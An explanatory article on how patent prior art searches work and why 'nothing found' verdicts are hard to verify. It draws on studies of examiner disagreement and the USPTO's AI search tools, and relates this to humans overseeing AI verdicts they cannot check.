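# Relying on AI verdicts that humans cannot check: lessons from prior art search

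## What a prior art search decides, and why "nothing found" is hard to check

A patent is a temporary right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. It generally lasts 20 years from the application date, and the inventor gets it in exchange for publishing a full description. Patent offices grant patents only for inventions that are new and that a competent person in the field would not have reached anyway. To check this, a patent examiner, an official with technical training, reads the application, searches for earlier material and decides whether to grant the patent. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) employed 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024 and received about 527,000 new applications that year, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews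 federal agencies for Congress. The USPTO granted about 365,000 patents that year.

The examiner's search can find a document that defeats the application, or it can find nothing. Patent offices now give parts of this search to AI systems, and people who have to rely on the result face very different demands depending on which one they get.

### From application to decision

In March 2013 the USPTO received an application for a device that trims animals' nails and claws. The published text, *Pressure Activated Clipper* (2014), describes a spring-loaded blade that the user cocks in advance. When the nail presses on a trigger, the blade shoots forward and cuts it. Most of the document explains the parts and how they move, and it ends with ten patent claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent would protect. Jiang and Goetz (2024), in *Natural Language Processing in Patents*,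 describe each claim as a single sentence setting out the features that make the invention new. The examiner compares earlier material with the claims feature by feature, so the result can depend heavily on which features the applicant included or left out.

The earlier material is called prior art, and it includes far more than patents. Under the USPTO's general guide for applicants, anything available to the public before the application's effective filing date counts, including a talk at a scientific meeting, a demonstration at a trade show, a remark on a radio show or a YouTube video. Under US law, another inventor's earlier application also counts from its filing date, although the office usually publishes it only after 18 months. An examiner who searches early may therefore be unable to see the document that matters.

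Under *2131 Anticipation*, a section of the USPTO's manual for examiners, a patent claim fails for lack of novelty only if a single earlier source discloses every element of it, expressly or inherently. If the examiner finds differences, the next question is whether the claim would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, given what was already known. A change of size or color, for example, is not ordinarily enough for a patent.

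The examiner sends the decision in a letter called an office action, which gives the reasons for any rejection. A first rejection is routine, and relatively few applications are approved as filed. The applicant can contest the rejection or narrow the patent claims, and the examiner then reconsiders the application. The second office action is usually final, and an applicant who still disagrees can appeal.

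For the clipper, the examiner cited six earlier patents. According to the patent searcher Thomas Wolff in *Mistakes Happen* (2019), the examiner rejected the first patent claim for lack of novelty over a patent on a hammer actuator for a gun, and found the other nine allowable. The wording of the first patent claim helps explain the rejection. After an opening phrase about grooming nails, it lists a trigger body, a pivot pin, a ball bearing, a spring and some screw receptacles, but no blade. Opening phrases about intended use do not always narrow a patent claim, according to USPTO's *2103 Patent Examination Process*, so a gun trigger with the same parts could be enough. Wolff thinks a simple reply could have won the applicants a patent, but they abandoned the application, and Wolff could not establish why.

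### A search that found nothing

Another inventor, Matthew Michel, later had much the same idea. Michel searched the USPTO's database of granted patents, not realizing that published applications were in a separate database, and found nothing of interest. Michel then hired an attorney, who suggested a professional search. The search firm reported four documents, two on animal nail clippers, one on hedge clippers and one on kitchen shears, none of which prevented a patent. The attorney therefore recommended going ahead and filed a provisional application, which secures a filing date without starting an examination. Michel then built a prototype.

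Eighteen months later, Michel came across Espacenet, a free patent database, and tried it out by searching for the invention's name, "trigger clipper". The search returned the 2014 application. Michel thought the two applications were so similar that the same inventor could have written both. Michel dropped the newer one, and product development stopped.

Wolff, whom Michel then hired to examine the search report, found that the search had retrieved the document. The searcher had run 43 queries, none of which contained the word "trigger". Query 36 had returned 61 patent families (groups of filings for one invention in different countries), including the 2014 application, but the report left it out. Wolff found evidence both for and against the searcher having gone through the list, and thought it likely that nobody had properly considered the document. The report listed the queries but not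 which results the searcher had read, so nobody could settle the question from the paperwork.

The searcher said the document was outside the scope of the job because the pressure of the nail releases the blade in that design, whereas the user releases it in Michel's. The searcher later admitted that the document was more relevant than anything in the report. The attorney said a search that followed every lead would cost six figures. Wolff accepts neither excuse. Wolff's judgment should be discounted somewhat, since Wolff was working for a client heading to arbitration and knew from the start which document to look for. To correct for hindsight, Wolff also built queries from the description of the invention and likely synonyms, and got about 100 candidates, again including the 2014 application.

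Neither Michel nor the search firm found the gun patent, or any of the other five patents that the examiner had cited against the earlier clipper. Wolff does not blame them for missing it, because the search covered nail clippers and, only to a limited degree, cutting tools in general. Still, two professional searches on nearly the same small mechanical device produced lists with no documents in common. One anecdote is little evidence of how often searches fail, but it shows how little a client can learn from the report. Michel could have read all four documents it listed and agreed that each was harmless without learning that the gun patent existed.

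### Why the two verdicts differ

When examiners reject a patent claim over prior art, they cite a document that anyone with the technical knowledge can compare with the claim. People do disagree about what a document discloses, and obviousness leaves much room for judgment, but both sides can read the text they are arguing about. A finding that no such document exists is harder to check because it covers everything anyone ever made public, in any language and any format. The only evidence anyone can offer for it is a record of where someone searched.

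The rules on when to stop searching follow the same split. The *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, cover searches on international applications. They let an examiner stop after finding documents that clearly show the whole subject matter lacks novelty. Otherwise, the examiner stops for "reasons of economy", once the probability of discovering more has become very low in relation to the effort needed. The examiner estimates that probability, and nothing in the search confirms the estimate. The American manual avoids this judgment by defining completeness through effort. Under *904.02 General Search Guidelines*, a search is complete when the examiner has fully considered each of the areas chosen for it.

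A search that finds nothing also has legal consequences. The US statute begins "A person shall be entitled to a patent unless", as quoted in an office action reproduced on the website Prosecution Insights. The burden is on the examiner, who under the USPTO's rules must state the reasons for any adverse action. If the search finds nothing and the application has no other defect, the applicant gets a patent that may last two decades.

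The best survey of how widely examiners search before they reach that point is a decade old. For GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Search Capabilities and Better Monitor Examiners' Work* (2016), auditors surveyed a random sample of 3,336 examiners, of whom 80% replied. An estimated 99% always or often searched US patents and applications, compared with 67% for foreign patents and 20% for foreign-language material other than patents. About half said it was somewhat or very difficult to find anything relevant in that last category. Experts whom GAO interviewed said that product manuals, offers for sale and software are also hard to find. Time was tight as well. Examiners had about 14 hours for an application on wire fabrics and 32 for one on database management, in which they had to read the application, do the search and write the office actions.

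### The odds after an empty search

Two numbers determine how much an empty search is worth. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone searches, that a defeating document exists. This is a base rate: how common such documents are among patent claims of the kind under examination. Let *r* be the chance that the search finds a defeating document if there is one. Then the chance that one exists although the search found none is

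p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

The formula is easiest to follow with a thousand patent claims. Suppose that *p* is 0.5, so that 500 of them have a defeating document somewhere and 500 do not. With *r* at 0.5, the search catches 250 of the bad ones and lets 250 through. The examiner now has 750 "nothing found" reports, and 250 of them, one in three, are wrong. With *r* at 0.9 only 50 bad ones get through, alongside the 500 good ones, and the share of wrong reports falls to about 9%. (This assumes that the examiner never mistakes a harmless document for a defeating one.) The base rate matters as much as the quality of the search:

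| Chance that a "nothing found" report is wrong | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| p = 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 9% |
| p = 0.8 | 67% | 55% | 29% |

A search that misses half of the prior art it looks for is therefore about as trustworthy when most applications are sound as an excellent search is when applications are mixed.

*r* is closely related to recall, the share of existing relevant documents that a search finds. The two can differ because a search needs to find only one defeating document. If two exist and a search has a 50% chance of finding each, independently, its recall averages 50% and *r* is 75%.

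Nobody observes *r* directly, because that would require knowing about the documents that searches missed. An office does see how often its searches succeed, but that rate is *p* multiplied by *r*. Suppose examiners find a defeating document for a quarter of all patent claims. If only a quarter of claims had one, the search is perfect and every "nothing found" report is right. If half had one, the search catches half of those, and a third of the "nothing found" reports are wrong. The success rate is the same in both cases, so an office cannot use it to tell them apart.

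Researchers partly address the problem by measuring recall against a list of documents already known to be relevant, as they now do for AI search agents. But that list comes from earlier searches, which also missed documents. In 2016 GAO found that the USPTO had no goals or indicators for the quality of its examiners' searches.

### Three senses of "cannot check"

People mean different things when they say they cannot check a verdict. They may mean that checking every one takes too much work. A second, equally thorough search of every application would roughly double the search work on half a million files a year and still miss some documents. But an office can do this for a sample of applications.

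They may also mean that the check will be possible only years later. Confidential applications eventually become public, and a company facing a lawsuit over a patent has reason to pay for a much deeper search than the examiner had time for. According to GAO, one type of challenge before the USPTO's appeal board led to the partial or complete invalidation of 719 patents between September 2012 and February 2016, based on prior art that the challengers submitted. GAO also cites a study in which about 40% of litigated patents turned out to be invalid. Neither figure gives *r*, because few patents are ever challenged, the weaker ones may well be challenged more often, and courts also strike down patents on grounds other than prior art.

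Or they may mean that no known method would settle the matter, however much money or time was available. Parts of patent law come close to this. For example, a court can rule on whether a skilled person in 2013 would have found the clipper obvious, but it can't observe the answer, because the skilled person is hypothetical.

Prior art searches are hard to check mostly because checking takes time and money. A document that would defeat the patent claim, if there is one, is usually available somewhere, and someone with enough time and a motive may find it. Finding one later proves a "nothing found" report wrong, but another empty search only makes the report more likely to be right. That second search adds less confidence if the second searcher has the same blind spots as the first.

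People who train and supervise AI systems face a similar problem. They must judge work that they could not have done or verified themselves, such as a report that a review of a very large program found no security flaws. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Putting a human at the end of the process does not by itself meet that requirement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, treats human oversight as another stage of verification whose own reliability has to be established. The human reviewer therefore has an *r* too, and it is usually unknown. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented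 case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Some AI verdicts may also be impossible to check by any known method, and patents offer less guidance for those.

Without repeating every search, people can use calibration, spot checks and appeals to decide how far to trust a search that found nothing. Verdicts are calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that those given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A spot check is a fresh, careful review of a sample of verdicts to estimate how many of the rest are wrong. An appeal lets an affected party, such as a rival company that a granted patent shuts out of a market, have the verdict reconsidered.

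## How far patent examiners disagree, and what their disagreement reveals

Researchers can measure how examiners differ, even though nobody can observe how many documents that would defeat a claim an examiner's search misses. They have compared examiners who handle similar applications in the same office and followed single inventions through several patent offices. If two examiners apply the same rules to the same claim and reach opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

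Patent examiners disagree a lot. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in law between countries and some from examiners reading the same document differently, but neither reveals much about the searches. To judge a "nothing found" report, we would want to know how often one examiner finds a document that another would have missed, which is the hardest source of disagreement to isolate.

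### Differences between examiners

For *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (2002), the economists Cockburn, Kortum and Stern interviewed about 20 current or former patent examiners and about as many patent attorneys. One informant told them that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners." The interviewees described searching as close to a personal craft. In mechanical fields, many examiners had long searched by looking through drawings in bins of paper patents, while in the life sciences they used algorithms to compare genetic sequences. Some kept their own collections of earlier documents, and examiners often returned to favorite patents that explained a field well. They learned the job over several years, as apprentices to a small number of senior colleagues.

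To see whether this mattered, the economists took 182 patents whose validity a US appeals court had ruled on between 1997 and 2000. They identified the 196 examiners responsible and collected 298,441 patents those examiners had handled. The examiners differed in ways that their technical fields did not explain. For example, some examiners' rate of citing patents they had examined themselves was more than three times the average.

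Examiners also differed in how often later patents cited the patents they had granted. Cockburn and colleagues treat a high citation rate as a sign that an examiner is generous, because patents with broad claims get in the way of more later inventions. The appeals court upheld 48% of the 182 patents. If an examiner's citation rate was one standard deviation higher, the estimated chance that the court would uphold the patent fell by more than 14 percentage points. The examiner's experience made no detectable difference. But the sample is small, and it is unusual because few disputes reach an appeals court. The court also struck down some of the patents for reasons unrelated to prior art, such as a poor description of the invention.

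In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat followed nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001, including those that failed, which avoided the problem of studying only litigated patents. They compared examiners within the same art unit, a group that handles closely related technology. Examiners in their first two years granted roughly 66% of their applications, and those with at least eight years' experience granted about 11 percentage points more. Among the applications that succeeded, the experienced examiners were also 13 percentage points more likely to have raised no objection. They cited about 1.7 fewer earlier patents than the newcomers' average of 6.5.

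Experience explains only a small part of the differences between examiners. In Lemley and Sampat's analysis, the art unit alone accounted for 18% of the variation in how many earlier patents an examiner cited, after a correction for the number of units. Adding the examiner's identity raised the figure to 53%. Examiners also differ in how heavily they make applicants edit the wording of their claims. *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, by Frakes and Wasserman, describes a study by Doug Lichtman of about 2,200 applications, in which differences between examiners accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in this editing.

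Lemley and Sampat say that their data on grant rates cannot show whether the veterans were granting weak applications or the newcomers were rejecting good ones. They do find it suggestive that the examiners who grant more also seem to search less.

### Less time, more grants

One reason for the veterans' leniency may be that they have less time. The USPTO expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the pay grades, and each promotion cuts the time for an application by roughly 10 to 15%. These are the hours that the office allowed in one of its most complex fields and one of its simplest:

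| Pay grade | Artificial intelligence | Compound tools |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 hours | 19.7 hours |
| GS-11 | 35.1 hours | 15.3 hours |
| GS-13 | 27.5 hours | 12.0 hours |
| GS-14 | 23.4 hours | 10.2 hours |

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these promotions as a natural experiment. They compared each examiner's work before and after a promotion, using data on 1.4 million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. This deals with a weakness in the January 2001 study, where the veterans might have been lenient all along and stayed in the job longer than their stricter colleagues.

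After promotions that cut the time they had for each application, examiners searched less, made fewer rejections over prior art and granted more patents. Obviousness rejections were especially affected, as one would expect if lack of time was the cause. A single document is enough to show that an invention isn't new, but to show that it is obvious, the examiner often has to find several documents that each disclose part of it and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. An examiner who runs out of time before finishing that argument has to grant the patent, because the burden of proof is on the patent office.

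Promotions also raise pay, but examiners get other raises that don't change their hours, which helps separate the effect of pay from the effect of hours. Supervision is harder to rule out, because the last two promotions in the range also let examiners sign off on some or all of their own decisions. The earlier promotions cut hours without giving examiners that power.

To conclude that more grants mean more wrong grants, we must also assume that examiners with enough time would on average decide correctly. Frakes and Wasserman's survey offers some support for this assumption, reporting that the extra patents examiners granted under time pressure did worse than the average US patent when the same inventions came before the European Patent Office (EPO). In the formula for an empty search, less time lowers *r*, the chance of finding a defeating document if there is one, but the "nothing found"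 report looks the same whether it took 45 hours or 23.

### Do some examiners get easier cases?

An examiner with a high grant rate might just receive better applications. Lemley and Sampat raised this possibility with about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors, who said no one sorted applications by quality. Within a narrow technical category, most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. For years, other economists relied on this near-random assignment.

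Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, tested whether applications are assigned to examiners at random, using 2.7 million applications and 12,338 examiners. They checked whether applications from the same technical subclass (the patent classification had more than 100,000 of them) went to the same examiners more often than chance would produce. About a quarter of these tests passed the strictest threshold they used, compared with about 1% expected under random assignment. The share was 59% in chemistry but only 2% in software and computer architecture, so whether assignment looks random depends a lot on the field.

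The objection is therefore correct about how the office works, at least outside computing, but it seems to explain little of the difference in leniency between examiners. Economists often measure an examiner's leniency by the share of *other* applications the examiner grants, then test how well it predicts whether a given application is granted. If lenient examiners merely worked in easy subclasses, leniency should largely stop predicting the outcome when applications are compared within the same subclass. Righi and Simcoe found that this control changed the estimate by only 5 to 10%. They also found little sign that supervisors steered unusually broad or important applications to particular examiners.

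So at least nine-tenths of the measured effect remains under the best control available. That control is imperfect because, even within a subclass, applications with similar wording tended to go to the same examiner. The nine-tenths figure describes the effect of leniency. The share of all decisions that depends on the examiner is much smaller, because many applications would get the same answer from almost any examiner.

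Examiners who saw many applications from the same subclass granted a smaller share of them, about 3 percentage points less for each standard deviation of specialization. Righi and Simcoe suggest that these specialists find relevant documents more easily because they know the field. If so, the same application has a different *r* depending on which examiner receives it.

### One invention, several offices

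A cleaner way to hold the application constant is to use inventions that more than one office has examined. Lemley and Sampat did this for the part of their sample that inventors had also filed in Europe. Leaving out cases that were still pending, the two offices' verdicts on 2,140 inventions were:

| | Not patented in the US | Patented in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected in Europe | 344 | 525 |
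| Patented in Europe | 128 | 1,143 |

The US office and the EPO disagreed on 653 inventions, or 31%, and in four out of five of those cases it was the US office that granted the patent. Veteran US examiners were more likely than newcomers to grant patents on inventions the EPO had rejected, but experience made no difference for inventions the EPO had patented. This fits the idea that veterans let weak applications through, if the EPO was right to reject them. Lemley and Sampat are reluctant to treat the EPO's decisions as a gold standard, because people also accuse the EPO of granting patents too easily.

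Lei and Wright (2009), in *Why Weak Patents?*, used European outcomes to test whether examiners can tell which applications are weak. They took 22,300 US patents filed between 1990 and 1995 whose owners had also sought European patents on the same inventions. The European Patent Office granted about 60% of the European applications and rejected 6%, while applicants withdrew 28%.

Lei and Wright then estimated how much the examiner of each US patent had missed. A patent analysis firm used software to flag earlier patents that had similar wording but were not cited in the US patent. They divided the number of flagged patents by the total number of flagged and cited patents, and called the result the share of missed prior patents.

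Lei and Wright found that patents with a higher missed share did better in Europe, even when they compared patents from the same examiner, in the same field and the same year. This is the opposite of what one would expect if examiners gave every application the same hurried search, since the patents with the most missed documents should then be the most likely to fail elsewhere.

They attribute this to examiners forming an opinion early and searching harder when they have doubts, since only a rejection requires evidence. A former examiner told them it was disheartening to suspect that an application was bad but be unable to find a document to prove it. Even an examiner who finds documents may eventually give in, because a determined applicant in the US can keep pursuing an application after a "final" rejection.

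The measure of missed documents is rough, because similar wording does not make a document relevant and the firm's method is a trade secret. Lei and Wright checked the measure on six well-known patents that the USPTO had revoked after a challenge. The software had flagged the documents used to defeat three of the patents, and a looser setting raised that to five. Noise of this kind would normally hide a pattern rather than create one, so the result deserves some weight. But the sample included only patents granted in the US, so the study can't show how well examiners sort the applications that failed.

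This can be consistent with the other studies, in which less searching went with more doubtful grants, because the comparisons differ. Lemley and Sampat compared different examiners, while Lei and Wright compared applications handled by the same examiner. An examiner may search too little overall and still spend the available hours on the right applications. The studies disagree about the remedy. Lei and Wright conclude that more resources would not do much and that the office should make it easier for examiners to reject applications. The promotion study suggests that more hours would help. Both could be true if examiners know roughly which applications are weak but need time to prove it.

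This makes it harder to judge a "nothing found" report by the effort behind it. A long search raises *r*, but it can also be a sign that the examiner thought a defeating document was likely to exist, and so that *p*, the chance that one exists, was already high. An excellent search of a doubtful application can therefore leave a higher risk of a missed document than a poor search of a sound one. A client who sees a long search record would benefit from knowing why the searcher kept going.

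### Separating stricter standards from mistakes

When researchers compare more than two offices, they can try to work out which one made the mistake. *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) covers 408,133 inventions that applicants filed between 2000 and 2006 in at least two of the five largest patent offices: those of the US, Europe, Japan, South Korea and China. For 31% of the inventions, at least one office granted a patent and at least one refused.

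Their statistical model gives each invention *i* a merit *c*, which is the same everywhere, and each office *j* a standard *s*. The office grants the patent if

c<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub> > 0

where *e* is a random term for whatever was peculiar to that examination, such as a strict examiner or a bad day. (The full model also adjusts for things like the number of patent claims and whether the applicant is local.) Since *e* follows a standard normal distribution, the chance of a grant is Φ(c<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The model cannot observe merit or standards directly. It estimates both from the pattern of decisions, much as one could estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exams from a large table of passes and fails.

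China's office had the lowest standard, which the model sets at 0. The others came out at 0.90 for the US, 1.21 for South Korea, 1.84 for Europe and 2.40 for Japan. An invention with a merit of 1.5 has about a 73% chance of a patent in the US and an 18% chance in Japan. In the model, if the US grants the patent and Japan refuses it, both decisions are correct by each office's own standard, but the reverse outcome counts as two mistakes.

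On this reckoning, different standards accounted for about two-thirds of the conflicts, and mistakes for the rest. The breakdown for granted patents is less intuitive:

| Office | Share of its patents refused elsewhere | Because its standard was lower | Because it misapplied its own standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 26.9% | 16.8% | 0.2% |
| United States | 25.2% | 19.2% | 1.2% |
| South Korea | 25.7% | 14.2% | 2.5% |
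| Europe | 21.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Japan | 13.9% | 1.7% | 9.5% |

Mistaken refusals by other offices make up the remainder. Japan's office, the strictest, has the most mistaken grants because more inventions fall short of a strict standard, and some of those are granted by chance. China's office appears to have made almost no mistaken grants because it refused so few applications.

The estimated error rate of 1.2% for the US is far below what courts find. In a study of 299 litigated US patents cited by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, about half turned out to be invalid. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because disputed patents are not typical and courts may be stricter than examiners. But the model can also miss errors, because it detects a mistake only where offices disagree. If every office that examined an invention missed the same document and granted the patent, the model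 counts all of those decisions as correct. De Rassenfosse and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and add that a company fighting a patent in court may turn up prior art that no examiner would have found.

A second difficulty matters more for judging searches. The model's "standard" is whatever an office does consistently. That includes real differences in law, such as Europe's greater reluctance to patent software and genes, but it would also include a consistent weakness in searching. If one office's examiners rarely read Japanese, and so regularly granted patents on things that Japanese documents already disclose, the model would assign that office a low standard, even though its law may be the same as everyone else's.

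These cases cannot be told apart from the decisions alone, but sometimes they can be from the files. Suppose the US had granted the nail clipper patent and Europe had refused it because of the gun patent. If the gun patent is not in the American file, the US examiner probably missed it, or saw it and did not recognize its importance. If it is in the file, the two examiners had the same evidence and disagreed about what it disclosed or what the law required. Only the first case is evidence against the search. Sorting cases this way requires reading the files one by one, so studies of hundreds of thousands of inventions use grants and refusals instead.

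### Estimating what two searchers both missed

If two people search for the same thing, the overlap between their lists helps estimate how many documents both missed. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that searcher A finds 8 relevant documents and searcher B finds 6, and that 3 are on both lists. B found 3 of A's 8 documents. If A's documents are a fair sample of all the relevant ones, B's recall is about 3/8. B's 6 documents are then about three-eighths of the total, which makes the total 16. In general:

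estimated total = (A's documents × B's documents) / shared documents = 8 × 6 / 3 = 16

Between them the searchers have seen 8 + 6 − 3 = 11 documents, so about 5 of the estimated 16 are still missing. This method estimates recall without a complete list of the relevant documents, which nobody has. The estimate is very unstable with numbers this small. If the searchers had shared 2 documents instead of 3, the estimated total would have been 24; with 4, it would have been 12. The two searches on nail clippers, which found six and four documents with none in common, give no estimate because the formula would divide by zero.

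The more serious problem is the assumption that the searches are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a document because A found it. If *a* and *b* are the two searchers' recall and *c* is the chance that both find a given document, the formula gives roughly the true total multiplied by *ab*/*c*. When the searches are independent, *c* equals *ab* and the estimate is right on average, or close to it. Searchers with the same habits find the same documents more often, so *c* is larger than *ab* and the estimate is too low.

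Suppose 16 relevant documents exist, and A and B still find 8 and 6 of them, but 5 of their finds overlap because they trained together. They have now found only 9 documents between them and missed 7. The formula estimates a total of 9.6, which would imply that they missed fewer than one. Shared habits leave more documents undiscovered while making the search look more complete.

Documents that neither searcher could have found make the estimate even less accurate. If another ten are in foreign product manuals that neither A nor B ever opens, the overlap and the estimate stay the same. The estimate covers only the kinds of places where at least one of them was looking.

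Patent examiners share many habits. GAO found in a survey that nearly all of them rely on US patents and few regularly search foreign-language material other than patents. A study of more than 1.5 million applications, described in Frakes and Wasserman's survey, found that the year an examiner joined the USPTO affected their grant rate for the rest of their career, apparently because of the training and office culture of the time. Patent offices also share work. They all receive the same search report on some international applications, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that agreements to share results can spread one office's wrong decision to the others.

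A second searcher who works differently would help, for instance someone who reads another language or uses other databases. But the two searchers can differ too much. If A searches only patents and B only journals, they will have almost no results in common, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. Still, for an office that wants to know what it is missing, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

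### Scoring a machine against an examiner

Developers who test an AI system on patents need reference labels, the answers against which to score it. Examiners' decisions are the obvious source, because there are millions of them, made by trained people who had to give reasons for every rejection. But these decisions are noisy, and the table of US and European verdicts shows how much this can matter. The EPO agreed with the US office on 69% of the 2,140 inventions. A program that always answered "grant" would have agreed with the US office on 78%, so scoring by agreement with that office would rank the program above the EPO.

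The noise is also lopsided. When an examiner rejects a patent claim over prior art, the label comes with a document that others can read. When an examiner grants a patent, the label is itself a "nothing found" report. Return to the thousand patent claims from the first section, 500 of which have a defeating document, and let the examiners' *r* be 0.7. They reject 350 and grant 650, including 150 that they should have rejected. Now score three imaginary systems against those decisions:

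| System | Agreement with examiners | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 85% | 100% |
| Copies the examiners exactly | 100% | 85% |
| Copies them, but also rejects 150 sound patent claims | 85% | 70% |

The flawless system and the worst one get the same score for agreement with examiners, and the system that repeats all of the examiners' errors scores highest. A developer who trains a model on examiners' decisions and selects the version with the highest agreement is pushing the model toward repeating those errors.

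A related problem arises when the labels are the documents examiners cited instead of the decisions they made. An examiner who has found enough to reject a patent claim may stop searching, and one who thinks an application is sound may hardly search. Their lists were never meant to be complete, so a system that finds a relevant document the examiner missed loses points for it unless somebody later reads the document.

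If the system finds a document that the examiner did not, a third person can compare it with the patent claim and decide, although a second opinion on obviousness can also be wrong, including those the USPTO's own reviewers give on samples of examiners' work. When the system and the examiner both find nothing, there is no document to compare. Their agreement is then useful only to the extent that they search in different ways, so a system that learned from examiners, or a second AI model that makes the same errors as the first, may add little.

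## AI search tools at the US Patent Office

Since 2021, the USPTO has been giving its examiners AI tools that look for patents resembling an application, whereas examiners usually start from keywords and classification codes. A second searcher helps most when it works differently from the first, and these tools could find documents that examiners' habits lead them to miss. Examiners have been required to use the tools since July 2025, but the office has had trouble showing that using them improves searches.

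### How the tools work

A keyword search returns documents that contain the words the examiner chose. This is how Michel's search firm could run 43 queries about a trigger-operated nail clipper without ever typing "trigger". A similarity search starts from a whole passage or document and ranks others by how closely they resemble it. Such tools commonly use a model to turn every text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. The program then sorts the collection by how close each list is to the query's list. A document can therefore rank high even if it and the query use different words for the same part.

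*USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Commerce Department, which includes the patent office, covers two AI search tools. More Like This Document, released in October 2021, lists documents similar to an "anchor" document that the examiner picks from an ongoing search. Similarity Search, released in September 2022, lists patent documents similar to text that the examiner selects from the application itself, such as the abstract.

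A third use began in October 2025, when the office started running an automatic search on some applications before any examiner had seen them. According to the USPTO's official notice, *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), the tool uses the application's description, patent claims, abstract and classification codes to search for similar material in US patents, published US applications and a collection of foreign patent documents. The applicant receives up to ten documents, ranked from most to least relevant.

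| Tool | Starting point | What the user gets | Where it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Like This Document | A document the examiner has already found | Similar documents | Prior art unlike the anchor |
| Similarity Search | Text the examiner selects from the application | Similar patent documents | Prior art outside patents, or visible mainly in drawings |
| Pre-examination search | The application's text and classification | Up to ten documents, ranked | The same, plus anything ranked eleventh or lower |

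*AI Use at the USPTO*, a newsletter from the law firm OBWB, questions how reliable Similarity Search can be when it uses only the text of an application. In mechanical fields, drawings can show that two inventions share a mechanism, such as a spring and a catch, even when their inventors described it in unrelated terms. More Like This Document has a different problem, because its results depend on the document the examiner starts from. An examiner who starts from a nail clipper will probably get more nail clippers, but the patent that defeated the first claim of the 2014 clipper application was for part of a gun.

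The USPTO trained the pilot's models on the text of patents and applications, their classifications, the documents they cite and human ratings of similarity. It left out the names of applicants, inventors and owners to avoid bias. Citations are sensible training data because they record which documents people thought relevant, but they also carry over the gaps in earlier searches. The human ratings and the text itself may make up for some of these gaps, so the models' results could still differ usefully from an examiner's. How much they differ has to be measured and can't be inferred from the list of training data.

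### What a ranked list leaves out

A ranking tool has no natural way to report that it found nothing, because some documents are always closer to the application than the rest. It can fill a list of ten whether the closest document defeats the patent claim or is almost irrelevant to it. An examiner or applicant has to read all ten and dismiss them to conclude that the search found nothing.

The notice applicants receive does little to help them take that step. It lists the documents in order of relevance, giving each one's number, date, inventor's name and classification. The order shows only that the first document ranks above the second, not whether either is close. The contents the USPTO specified for the notice do not include a score, an estimate of how many relevant documents lie outside the ten, or the chance that a defeating document exists. An office could add a similarity score,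 but it would not be a probability unless someone had checked it against results.

The date of the search also limits what it can find. The pilot's search runs before examination and covers only public documents, so a rival's application filed a month earlier would probably still be secret and not appear. That application will usually be public by the time an examiner takes up the case, because the wait for a first office action is long (22.2 months on average in February 2026). A list of harmless documents therefore gives an applicant less reason for confidence in the first few months than the same list would two years later.

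Wrong classification codes are another possible source of error. Examiners complained to GAO that the office often sends applications to people without the right expertise. They also said that a wrongly classified application later becomes a wrongly classified patent, which is hard to find and clutters the category it was put in. The USPTO uses some of the same codes to choose the examiner and to guide the pilot's search, so a wrong code could both send an application to an examiner who does not know the field and steer the search toward the wrong documents. These errors would be correlated, so the examiner and the search together would be a weaker check than they appear to be.

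The pilot improves on Michel's search report in one respect. The office puts a copy of the list in the application file, which the public can read once the application is published. If a patent is later ruled invalid because of a document on the list, anyone can see that the tool had found it. But examiners have to record a listed document only if they use it to reject a patent claim. If they look at a document and decide not to use it, they don't have to explain why, and the file may not show how carefully they read it.

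### Few takers for the pilot

The USPTO promoted the pilot at its launch as a "top ten list" of potential prior art issues. An applicant who sees a damaging document early can narrow the patent claims before the examiner reads them, ask for a delay, or abandon the application and recover some of the fees. Michel would have benefited from such a list before building a prototype, if it had included the 2014 application. (Michel had filed only a provisional application, though, and the pilot excluded those.)

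The office planned to accept at least 1,600 applications, 200 from each of its technology centers that handle ordinary patents. In March 2026 it doubled the target to 3,200 and waived the $450 fee. By April 16 it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). The 76 grants were less than 5% of the original target. On April 16 the office also extended the deadline from April 20 to June 1 to gather more information on the program's effectiveness. It has since closed the pilot to new petitions, and its page for the program has no results.

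IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) takes the low participation as a sign that patent attorneys doubted the quality of the lists. That may be part of it, but applicants had other reasons to stay out. They had to petition on the day they filed, use a particular file format and, at first, pay a fee. They may also have disliked paying to put damaging documents in their own file. Low participation is therefore weak evidence about how well the tool searches.

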